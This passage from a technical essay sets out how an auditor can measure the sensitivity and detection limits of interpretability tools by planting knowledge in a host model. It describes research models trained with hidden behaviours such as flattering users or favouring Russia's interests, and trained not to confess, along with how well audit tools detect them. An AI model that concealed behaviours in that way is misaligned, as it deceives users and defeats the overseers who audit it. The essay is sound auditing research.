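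An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are false. Before the main training, both of its models learn from summaries that Claude writes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) replaced these summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Presumably the two models had learned a private code in which a false sentence could carry the right information. Likewise, if the starting summaries are mostly about people, the autoencoder might describe a chemistry model's activations as stories about people, whatever the chemistry model knows.

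### Running the search blind

Keeping the searcher blind matters even more with these tools than with a probe, because a searcher who knows the answer can also reword a question or interpret a vague sentence too generously. The auditor could give the host and the sham copy random code names, then ask a colleague to search both and report any knowledge of people, minds or the model itself.

The colleague needs text to run through the models. For facts about invented people, the auditor can supply the names from both the planted and the withheld items, so that the list doesn't reveal which were planted. The search is still easier than a real one, because nobody has a list of the people the original chemistry model might know about. A second round with ordinary chemistry papers and no names would give a more realistic rate.

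Before starting, the colleague should write down the layers, the questions, the number of samples and the time allowed, then follow the same plan for each copy. Otherwise, a colleague who finds something in one copy will be tempted to look harder there, which would undermine the comparison. The colleague hands over a written list of claims about each copy before learning which is which.

Somebody else, who also shouldn't know which items were planted, then decides whether each claim matches an item. This judge needs a rule for vague claims such as "The model associates people with fear," which could match almost anything. A reasonable rule is to count a claim only if a reader could use it to pick the right answer from several alternatives, for example that Tomas Verrin fears dogs rather than heights or trams.

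Suppose the claims about the host match 12 of the 40 planted items and 2 of the 40 withheld ones. The sensitivity is then 30% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the claims about the sham copy match 3 of the same 40 planted items, most of the host's 12 matches probably reflect what it learned. If they match 10, the searcher or the translator could have got nearly all of the host's 12 from the names or the general style of the documents, as the translator did with Mohammad Aziz. The comparison only works if the colleague uses the same tool on both copies, because oracles trained separately on each could miss different items.

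The withheld items can't replace the sham copy here, because they show how often the searcher makes lucky guesses about people who never appeared in training, but not what it can guess about people who did. Subtracting the sham copy's activations from the host's might make the planted items easier to find, but the auditor couldn't do the same for knowledge that nobody planted.

The planted items also have to include kinds that nobody used to develop the tool. If the colleague tunes an oracle on secret words and the auditor then plants more secret words, the result shows only how well the tool finds secret words. The auditor could instead let the colleague practise on person facts in a separate host and save the psychological regularities, the false-belief stories and the facts about the model for the test. She should report sensitivity separately for each kind, as she does for each form of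 training text.

It would be better to have several colleagues search independently, because readers notice different things. With only one searcher, the auditor can't tell whether a missed item was hard to find or that person just overlooked it.

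## Measuring the weakest signal a probe can find

The sensitivity an auditor measures depends on how strongly she plants the knowledge. If 40,000 documents mention that Tomas Verrin is afraid of dogs, her probe may detect this fact every time and still miss something that the chemistry model learned from three passing remarks. She therefore needs a detection limit as well as a detection rate. The detection limit is the weakest signal that her method finds with a stated probability at a stated false-alarm rate.

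### What a perfect score leaves open

The finetuned model in Ferrara's introspection study, which made no errors in 100 altered and 100 sham trials, was an easy positive control. Ferrara gives its score as d′ (d-prime), which psychologists use to measure how well someone tells a signal from noise:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who says yes equally often with and without a signal has a d′ of 0, no matter how often they say yes.

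The finetuned model made no errors and scored a d′ of 5.15, the highest score that 200 trials can produce. The formula would give infinity for zero errors, so the calculation counts half an error in each set of 100 trials. A signal twice as strong would have scored the same, and a weaker one might have too, because zero errors in 100 trials means only that the true error rate is probably below 3%. Error rates of 3% in both sets correspond to a d′ of about 3.8.

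The pipeline works, but it needs enough trials to detect a signal with a d′ of 0.3. In a simulation by Ferrara, testing 32 items gave a 95% confidence interval about 1.2 wide on the d′ scale, so an experimenter who measured 0.3 could not have distinguished it from zero. The study's linear probes had a similar limit. With 48 test examples, probes trained on shuffled labels reached 62.5% accuracy about one time in twenty, so a genuine signal that gave 60% would have been indistinguishable from chance.

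### Turning a null result into a bound

When a result isn't statistically significant, there may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test helps distinguish these cases. The experimenter chooses a margin δ and checks whether the data rule out AUCs at or above 0.5 + δ and at or below 0.5 − δ. If they do, the true AUC is probably within δ of chance. A small study can't pass this test with a narrow margin, because its results are too uncertain.

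Ferrara turned the test around and reported the smallest margin that the data would support:

δ = (measured AUC − 0.5) + z × (standard error),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials in two models, the AUC of 0.5007 gave a δ of 0.0011. If these models' yes-or-no reports carry any information about the alterations, it is too little for anyone to use.

The estimate depends on how answers that the scoring program couldn't read are handled. Leaving out pairs with such answers gave a d′ of 0.0039, while counting an unreadable answer as no evidence of an alteration gave −0.122. Neither figure suggests that the models can detect alterations, but the difference between them is about 32 times the size of the first.

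A bound also applies only to the output the experimenter measured. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always answered that nothing had changed, so its answers had an AUC of exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials, and separated the two with an AUC of 0.647.

If her probe had a measured AUC of exactly 0.5 on 400 flask stories, half of each kind, the auditor could also calculate an upper bound of about 0.55 on its true AUC. But she wants to know about the model's knowledge, and it isn't obvious how much a model could know about belief while the probe's AUC is 0.54.

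### How weak a signal can hide in 400 stories

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives a formula that helps answer this. The paper studies probes for social bias, which easily separate "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" but do much worse on text where most sentences don't mention anyone's gender. The auditor may have the same problem, because the chemistry model might represent what Anna believes only in the few stories that read like a laboratory report.

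Let a be the share of texts that carry the signal. Among those texts, the probe's scores for the two classes (Anna right and Anna wrong) form two bell curves of equal width, with centres s standard deviations apart. Scores for the remaining texts, whatever their class, form a bell curve halfway between those two. If every text carries the signal, s equals d′.

The AUC compares a random positive text with a random negative one. With probability a², both texts carry the signal. Their average scores then differ by s, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the positive text scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With probability 2a(1 − a), only one text carries the signal, which halves the gap and gives Φ(s/(2√2)). With probability (1 − a)², neither does, and the result is a coin flip. Adding these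 together gives

AUC = a²Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2.

For s = 2, the AUC is 0.92 if every text carries the signal, 0.65 if 30% do and 0.55 if 10% do. No probe, linear or not, can do better under these assumptions.

To find the smallest share that a probe can detect, Hai and Li compared this AUC with those a useless probe could get by chance. On n test texts, half in each class, a useless probe's AUC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). To limit false alarms, the auditor reports a finding only if the AUC is at least z₁ standard deviations above 0.5. To detect a real signal with a chosen probability (the power of the test), the probe's true AUC has to be at least z₁ + z₂ standard deviations above 0.5. For 5% false alarms, z₁ = 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ = 0.842.

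When the signal is small, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by about as/(2√π). Setting this equal to (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n) gives the threshold

a* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n).

With s = 2 and n = 400, that is 2.05 × 2.487/(2 × 20), or about 0.13. If the chemistry model represented Anna's belief in fewer than about 13% of the stories, even the best possible probe would miss it more than one time in five.

This threshold is an approximation for small signals. Solving the full formula for 400 texts gives somewhat larger shares.

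| Separation s | a* from the approximation | a* from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Above an s of about 6, a stronger signal hardly raises the AUC, because the texts that carry it are already easy to separate and the probe can still only guess on the others. With s = 0.25, the AUC would be only 0.570 even if every text carried the signal. The auditor needs 0.572, so with 400 stories she falls just short of 80% power. The AUC she needs is 0.072 above chance, a gap statisticians call the minimum detectable effect.

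Adding stories lowers the limit slowly. For s = 2, she needs about 790 stories to find a signal that is present in 10% of them, 3,100 for one in 5%, and 76,000 for one in 1%.

In practice, the auditor's limit will be higher than a*, because a* assumes the best possible probe. In simulations by Hai and Li, trained probes needed a share 2 to 2.5 times as large, which would be around 0.3 in this example. Cross-validation, in which she trains and tests the probe on different parts of the same set of stories, also makes chance results vary more. Hai and Li allow for a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, which nearly doubles the number of stories she needs. Searching many layers also raises the limit. If she tests 24 and divides the 5% false-alarm rate between them, a* rises from 0.14 to 0.21.

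The formula worked well on real models. Hai and Li tested six models on four kinds of bias. They estimated s from sentences that all contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", then used the formula to predict the AUC at nine values of a. The average error for each combination of model and bias was typically about 0.015.

When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases, although s ranged from about 8 to 40. A perfect AUC, like a d′ of 5.15, shows that a signal is strong but not how strong. The sentences came from templates, and when a language model paraphrased them, the AUC stayed close to 1 but s fell by about half or more. An auditor who writes all her stories from one template could likewise make planted knowledge easier to find, and she couldn't tell this from a perfect AUC.

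A more flexible probe probably won't make a weak test more sensitive. With 300 sentences, linear probes detected the bias in 69 of 72 settings, compared with 53 for a small neural network and 46 for a kernel method. Having so few examples hurt the flexible probes more than their flexibility helped.

The formula also assumes that texts without the signal contain no information about the class. This wasn't true of Hai and Li's neutral sentences. Probes trained on words like "man" and "woman" partly separated neutral sentences about male-dominated professions from the others, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. The auditor's stories may contain similar hints, so she should treat a* as an approximate limit. She also doesn't know a or s for the original chemistry model, but she can state which combinations of the two her search would probably have found.

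### Checking whether a position can show anything

A larger sample won't help if the auditor looks at a layer or token where even known positives are hard to detect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes such a case in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. The experiment tested whether the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing a request lies in a three-dimensional subspace associated with moral content, by measuring the fraction of the direction's length that remains after projection onto the subspace.

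A fraction of 0.3 means little on its own, so Reblitz-Richardson places each measurement on a calibration ladder with a floor, a matched null and a positive band. The matched null comes from random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. The positive band is the range of scores for directions already known to be moral, each scored against a subspace built without it. If the positive band is well above the null, the experimenter can see which of the two the measurement resembles.

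In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at a token just before the model's reply, the known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null of 0.557 (the 95th percentile for random directions). A refusal direction that scored 0.2 would have looked unrelated to morality, but so would the known moral directions. A low score at that position therefore could not show that anything was absent.

The activations at that token varied in too few directions to distinguish the moral directions from random ones. One estimate of the effective number of directions is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction. It was 14.7 at this token and 40 to 63 in the text of the request. In a space with about 15 dimensions, a random direction typically has a projection of about √(3/15) = 0.45 onto any three-dimensional subspace, so the random directions scored about as high as the moral ones.

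A null can also be too high because a few dimensions account for most of the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance and the null reached 0.92, which left almost no room for a positive result. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance helped, but it can also remove real structure.

The auditor can build a ladder for each layer and token she probes, with planted items as the positive band and the sham copy as part of the null. If weakly planted items score no higher than the null at some layer, she can't conclude anything about knowledge that weak from a negative result there, even if the probe detects strongly planted items at that layer. Accuracy can vary greatly between layers. In one of Ferrara's models, a linear probe identified alterations with 75% accuracy at the layer where they took place, but made no errors on 48 test examples several layers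 later.

Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect before running an experiment, because more data doesn't always help. One test on Llama-3.1-8B used harmful requests that the model already refused 83% to 100% of the time, so the refusal rate had little room to rise. The calculation showed that no feasible number of extra requests would give a clear answer.

### Allowing for an uncertain baseline

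Even at a suitable layer, an auditor can mistake noise in her baseline for a signal. Braun found this when testing for contamination in models with known exposure to a benchmark. The method trains probes at every layer to separate questions in a model's training data from unseen questions, then compares the pattern of accuracy across layers with a baseline from unseen questions alone.

Braun used public models with 1.4 billion parameters. Their developers had inserted randomly selected test questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, into the training data. The questions appeared 7 times in one model's training data and 50 times in the other's. Braun gave the probes either the full record or only the question, and calculated p, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance.

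| Times inserted | Text the probe read | p with the baseline treated as exact | p with the baseline's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |

Only one of the four tests seemed to detect contamination, and it did so on the model with less exposure. More repetition should have left a clearer trace, so Braun checked the baseline, which came from a random split of the unseen questions. Over eight splits, the baseline for this test varied 1.31 times as much as the chance results in the original calculation. Combining both sources of variation makes the spread √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide. The result fell from 2.4 to about 1.5 standard deviations above chance, and the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so Braun reported no detection.

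The method found nothing even in a model trained on the questions 50 times, so finding nothing in a model that might have been trained on a benchmark once or twice would be very weak evidence that the benchmark was not in its training data.

The auditor's comparison between the host and the sham copy has the same weakness. With only one sham copy, she can't tell how much its score would change if she trained it with a different random seed. She should train several and include the variation between their scores in her uncertainty. This will usually raise her detection limit, but it will keep her from mistaking the quirks of one sham copy for planted knowledge.

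In Braun's simulations, the method had 80% power when the signal raised probe accuracy by roughly one to two percentage points. Braun could not convert that gain into a number of exposures without an experiment that tests several doses, which Braun has planned but not run. In that experiment, Braun would insert questions between 0 and 32 times and find the smallest number of insertions that the method detects with 80% power.

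### Injecting a signal of known strength

Training models at many doses takes a lot of compute. An experimenter can instead add a signal of known strength to measurements already recorded, as Truong (2026) did in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong trained small models on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Truong tested whether 15 measurements of a partly trained model's internals could help match it with a model from another run that would respond similarly to a temporary change in training.

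The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%. But 30% of the control runs, in which Truong had shuffled the part of the measurements that should have mattered, did at least as well. To find out how strong a signal had to be for the test to detect it, Truong added to the measurements a signal aligned with the models' true responses, at strengths from 0 to 4. At a strength of 0.5, about 20% of the controls still did as well as the real measurements. At strengths of 1 and above, 1.6% did.

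The test might well have missed the signal of this kind in the original measurements, which was 0.092 on a common scale, nearly eight times weaker than the test's threshold of 0.710. Truong argues that poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain the null result, but this argument holds only for signals at or above the threshold.

The injected signal was also linear, and Truong notes that the calibration doesn't cover other kinds, such as nonlinear structure. The auditor could run a similar test by taking the direction that best separates planted facts in the host and adding it, at increasing strengths, to the original chemistry model's activations. This would show her, without any further training, how strong a signal in that direction has to be before her probe finds it. But her test would have the same restriction. A linear probe is especially good at finding such a signal, so the measured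 limit will be too optimistic if the chemistry model represents beliefs in a more complicated way. Planting facts through training is slower, but it lets her test forms of storage that she didn't design.

### Plotting detection rate against dose

Planting facts lets the auditor express her detection limit as a number of documents. She randomly assigns each fact to one of several doses and sets the probe's threshold so that 5% of the withheld facts exceed it. Suppose she plants 40 facts about people at each of six doses and gets these results.

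| Documents per fact | Facts detected, out of 40 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (withheld) | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 3 | 8% |
| 300 | 6 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 33 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 37 | 93% |
| 30,000 | 38 | 95% |

She plots the detection rate against the dose, using a logarithmic scale for the dose because it covers such a wide range. The six planted doses form an S-shaped curve, which she can describe with

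P(D) = f + (c − f)/(1 + (m/D)ʰ).

Here D is the dose, f is the false-alarm rate, c is the detection rate where the curve levels off, m is the dose halfway up the curve, and h controls its steepness. A curve with f = 0.05, c = 0.95, m = 1,000 and h = 1.74 fits these counts closely. It reaches 80% detection at about 2,500 documents, which is her detection limit at a 5% false-alarm rate.

With 40 facts per dose, this limit is rough. Detecting 33 of 40 facts at 3,000 documents is compatible with a true detection rate from 68% to 91%. If she wants to be fairly confident that the rate is at least 80%, she should use 10,000 documents as her limit, because the interval there runs from 80% to 97%. She could narrow the range by planting more facts at doses where the curve is steep. Facts planted at 100 or 30,000 documents help little in locating where the curve crosses 80%, although they do show where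 it starts and levels off.

The curve may never reach 80%. If it levels off at 60%, more documents won't help, perhaps because the host stores the other facts in a form that the probe can't read. As with sensitivity, the auditor should report a separate curve for each kind of knowledge and each form of training text.

At low doses, the probe may find nothing because the host hasn't learned the fact. To check this, she can plot the share of facts that pass the behavioural check on the same graph. Suppose that curve reaches 80% at 1,000 documents, but the probe's curve doesn't reach 80% until 2,500. The host can then use many facts before the probe can find them, and she would do better to test the original chemistry model's behaviour than to probe it. If the probe's curve rises first, the probe can find knowledge too weak to show in behaviour, and she has a good reason to use it on a model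 whose behaviour shows no sign of the knowledge.

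## Whether planted knowledge is easier to find than knowledge learned in ordinary training

A detection limit of 2,500 documents measures how well the auditor's probe finds facts that she planted. To apply it to the original chemistry model, she has to assume that unplanted knowledge is equally easy to detect, which is called the transfer assumption. Most of the evidence suggests that unplanted knowledge is harder to detect, at least when the facts were planted by a short burst of finetuning on one subject. But planted knowledge could be harder to find in some cases, and nobody seems to have measured the difference for knowledge of people.

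### A trace in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for planted knowledge in text that has nothing to do with it. They ran 10,000 web texts through a finetuned model and through the same model from before finetuning. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they computed

δ = average of (activation after finetuning − activation before finetuning).

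For a model that had learned false facts about baking, translating δ on random web text into vocabulary put "culinary" among the top words, even though δ should have meant little on such text. With δ added to its activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about a method for baking cakes.

The experiment covered 33 finetuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played the secret-word game, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the translated words and the altered answers for each model and tried to identify the purpose of the finetuning. A second model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

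| What the agent had | Broad goal identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The agent was more than twice as good at naming the goal when it had activation differences and, by Minder and colleagues' count, over 30 times better at the details.

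They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always expecting cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value from before finetuning. The models got worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

Broader training doesn't seem to leave such a clear trace. Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after general chat training and found little or no trace. If the chemistry model picked up knowledge of people from scattered remarks, that knowledge probably left no such trace either.

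The auditor couldn't use activation differences on the original chemistry model anyway, because the method needs a copy from before the model learned what she is looking for. She has such a copy for the host but not for the original, which learned its chemistry and anything it knows about people in the same training run. If she measured sensitivity with this method, the result would apply to a search she can't run on the original.

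The trace could still inflate the results of searches that don't compare two models. In one case, Minder and colleagues could read words about the planted subject directly from the finetuned model's activations, without subtracting another model's. An activation oracle might do the same. A linear probe trained and tested within the host should benefit less. If every activation shifts by the same δ, the probe's score changes by w·δ on positive and negative texts alike, so its AUC stays the same.

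### How the training method changes the result

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each model's behaviour with either synthetic documents describing it or transcripts of an assistant displaying it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per run.

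| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as if from the user | 53.2% |
| Continuing many answers from a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chat.

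Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then with the milder method. The agent's success rate on these models averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on transcripts and then with the milder method, the rates were 34.4% and 33.5%. On models trained with the stricter method, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on transcripts and then with the stricter method.

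The transcripts may be a better guide for the auditor than the documents. Chemistry papers rarely explain how people form beliefs, but they often show people doing it, as when two groups argue over a measurement. If she plants psychology through documents that state it outright, she may be testing the easier case. But the success rates also depend on how well each model conceals its behaviour, which isn't a concern with an ordinary chemistry model. There is also no false-alarm rate, because every model in the set had a behaviour to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their harder models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

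Differences in how strongly models show a behaviour don't fully explain such gaps. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless habits each, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles still varied widely between training methods.

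The most realistic method, which added the habit to data from a stage of the base model's original training, produced the lowest or second-lowest oracle scores for nearly every habit. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a habit. Oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on these new models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. An auditor therefore can't assume that two facts are equally easy to find just because the model uses them equally well.

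### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on behaviour that had not been planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An agent read a transcript of such a behaviour and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it.

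Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped agents investigate planted behaviours, but none of them improved the agent's predictions here. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

The two kinds of test differ in more than whether the knowledge was planted. In this one, the agent had to judge what caused a behaviour, and the tools rarely revealed causes. The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the right kind of causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The auditor only wants to know whether a concept is present, so the result is less discouraging for her than it first appears.

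### How recently the model learned something

A model's activations also carry information about when it learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a random string so the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. A linear probe classified names as coming from the first set or the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names left out of the probe's training data.

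The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. Names absent from the training data were at the far end, beyond the oldest set. A probe that seems to detect whether a model has learned about a person may therefore be partly detecting how recently the model was trained on text about them.

This trace is hard to remove. After 30 further passes over all six sets shuffled together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%. The trace also appeared after low-rank finetuning of a larger model, where a probe reached about 85%. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) only when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the sets from the start.

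Planted facts are usually the last thing a host learns. A probe could therefore separate Tomas Verrin from a withheld person just because the host was recently trained on text about Tomas and never on text about the other person. The sham copy is a better control because it was trained on text about Tomas just as recently. Remarks about people were probably spread throughout the original chemistry model's training, so a probe that relied on recency would have little to detect there.

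### Why planted knowledge could be harder to find

The original model may have seen some facts about people far more often than the host saw any planted fact. In a million papers, it may have seen authors defend their own results hundreds of thousands of times. Merullo and colleagues found that frequent relations tend to be easier to read with a linear method, so a probe might find this regularity more easily than Tomas's fear of dogs. When Minder and colleagues trained on fewer documents, both the trace and the model's belief in the planted fact weakened.

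Low-rank updates might store a fact in an unusual place for which a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text has no feature. But in Minder and colleagues' experiments, full finetuning left only slightly stronger traces than low-rank updates did.

A planted fact can also be harder to recognise when it conflicts with what the model already knows, as happened with Slocum and colleagues' most egregious falsehoods. For example, an invented rule that scientists readily give up their theories might conflict with what the model has learned from papers.

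The host may also lack the concepts that would normally support a fact. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers a rough parallel in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. On viral tests, a model trained without viral proteins had a rank correlation 0.116 lower than an unfiltered model's. After both models were finetuned for 3,000 steps on a mixture that included viral proteins, the gap was still 0.063, although this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another copy of the filtered model, which was trained on the withheld proteins before the same finetuning, ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model.

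A chemistry model finetuned on facts about Tomas might likewise still lack much of what models normally learn about people. It could store "afraid of dogs" as a phrase that follows his name, with no connection to avoidance or distress. A probe for fear would then miss it, even if the same probe could find fear in a model that had learned the concept.

Finetuning may also damage a host in ways that make planted knowledge harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models using the logit lens, which translates activations into vocabulary. The planted habit was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Results were mixed for medical models that Wang and colleagues trained to be biased. Models with a planted racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept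 more medical knowledge, but models with a planted gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat ability. These are only correlations, but the auditor should check that planting hasn't made her host worse at chemistry.

### Choosing a host

The auditor could plant facts in a general model, in a copy of the chemistry model, or in a new chemistry model trained on those facts from the start.

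| Host | Supporting concepts | Trace of recent training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Already present | Likely | Already knows a great deal about people |
| Copy of the chemistry model | May be missing | Likely | Some facts may not take |
| Chemistry model with facts mixed in from the start | Could develop during training | Probably absent | Needs a full training run |

General models are the most convenient to use, and nearly all the published results come from them. But a general model can connect a planted fact about Tomas to everything it has already learned about fear, dogs and glassblowers. A high detection rate in a general model would show that the auditor's tools work, but not that they would find a faint concept of fear in a model trained on chemistry.

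A copy of the chemistry model has the same layers and knowledge of chemistry as the original, so a probe direction fitted on chemistry questions is more likely to work in both. If the copy fails to learn some of the planted facts, the behavioural check can reveal this. But the facts are still planted after the rest of the training, so the copy may have both the trace that Minder and colleagues found and the one that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

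Mixing the facts into the training data from the start, as Wei and colleagues did, most closely matches how the original model could have learned about people. But a new training run produces different internal directions, so the auditor would have to refit her probes. She would also need to train a sham model from the start, which doubles the amount of training.

She could reduce the cost by making the comparison in small chemistry models. She would plant the same facts at the same doses, from the start of training in some models and by later finetuning in others. If her probe found 80% of the late facts and 50% of the early ones, she would know that late planting makes facts easier to find, at least in small models. She could then run most of her tests on a copy of the full-sized model and treat the detection rates as too high. As a compromise, she could restart training from a halfway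 checkpoint and mix the facts into the remaining papers.

### Reference materials in clinical chemistry

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they check an instrument with a manufactured sample, which may contain the right amount of a substance and still behave differently from a patient's blood. A reference material that behaves like real samples is called commutable. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that a given amount of the substance should produce the same response in the reference material as in routine samples, across different measuring systems.

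Suppose two methods for measuring lead agree on patients' blood, but the second gives a result twice as high as the first on a manufactured sample. The sample isn't commutable for those two methods, and a laboratory that used it to calibrate one against the other would introduce an error. The sample might still be commutable for a different pair of methods.

Samples of cytomegalovirus, a common virus, show how this can happen. Laboratories have trouble getting enough virus from patients, so the international standard contains virus grown in tissue culture. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* describes a matrix effect, in which the material surrounding the virus, here whole blood, changes the measurement. Like cultured virus, the auditor's synthetic documents are easy to produce in quantity, but they may put knowledge into the model in a form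 that rarely arises in ordinary training.

To test commutability, a laboratory measures natural samples with two methods and works out how the two sets of results are related. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* did this with 30 nasal swabs. Two candidate standards fell within the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new natural sample should usually fall. Blood serum at its higher concentration fell well outside, so it was a poor standard for nasal samples even though it contained antibodies.

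The auditor could use a behavioural test and her probe as the two methods. For each fact, let b be how strongly the model prefers the right ending to a passage, and p how strongly the probe prefers the right answer. Suppose that for facts the model learned naturally,

p = 0.2 + 0.5b,

with a typical scatter (standard deviation) of 0.3. A natural fact with b = 2 should have a p of about 1.2, and 95% of such facts should fall between roughly 0.6 and 1.8. If planted facts with b = 2 mostly have a p of 2.3, the probe finds them more easily than natural facts that the model uses just as well. Szablewski and colleagues' habits would probably fail a test like this, since models with equally strong habits gave the oracles very different scores.

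She would need a fair number of natural facts for this, covering the same range of b as the planted ones. A noisy probe could make the interval so wide that almost any planted fact would pass. Because commutability depends on the pair of methods, a pass for her linear probe wouldn't apply to an activation oracle. She should probably repeat the test if she changes how she writes the documents. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar issue for laboratories that replace one batch of a calibrator with another.

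The original chemistry model can supply facts about compounds that it learned in ordinary training, but no confirmed facts about people. Planted facts about compounds might pass the test while planted facts about people fail it, and a researcher couldn't find that out from this model.

### Easy cases in diagnostic testing

Even when the test cases are real, they may be easier than the cases that matter. Doctors call this spectrum bias. A scan might find 95% of large tumours and 40% of small ones, so a study with mostly large tumours would exaggerate how well the scan works in routine screening. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it in a low-risk population instead of a high-risk one.

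The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which diagnostic accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. This is presumably a ratio of odds, since a percentage couldn't rise that far. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses a closer parallel to the auditor's doses, an experiment on police examiners trained to recognise drug use. The examiners were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested at more than one dose. The experiment's headline results came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

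Leaving out borderline cases creates the same bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates this by removing 241 people with intermediate antibody levels from its data, leaving 615 clear-cut cases. An auditor who drops every planted fact that fails the behavioural check makes a similar selection.

If the auditor knew the mix of strong and weak knowledge in the original model, she could correct for this by weighting her results:

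sensitivity = (share strong × rate for strong) + (share weak × rate for weak).

Suppose her probe finds 90% of strongly planted facts and 20% of weakly planted ones. If she plants equal numbers of each, her measured sensitivity is 55%. But if only 10% of what the chemistry model knows about people is strong and the rest is weak, the probe's sensitivity to that knowledge is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%. She doesn't know the real mix, so she should report the two rates separately and show the sensitivity that different mixes would imply.

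Weighting can't correct for a lack of commutability, though. If planted facts are easier to find than natural ones of the same strength, both the 90% and the 20% are too high.

### Making planted facts more like natural ones

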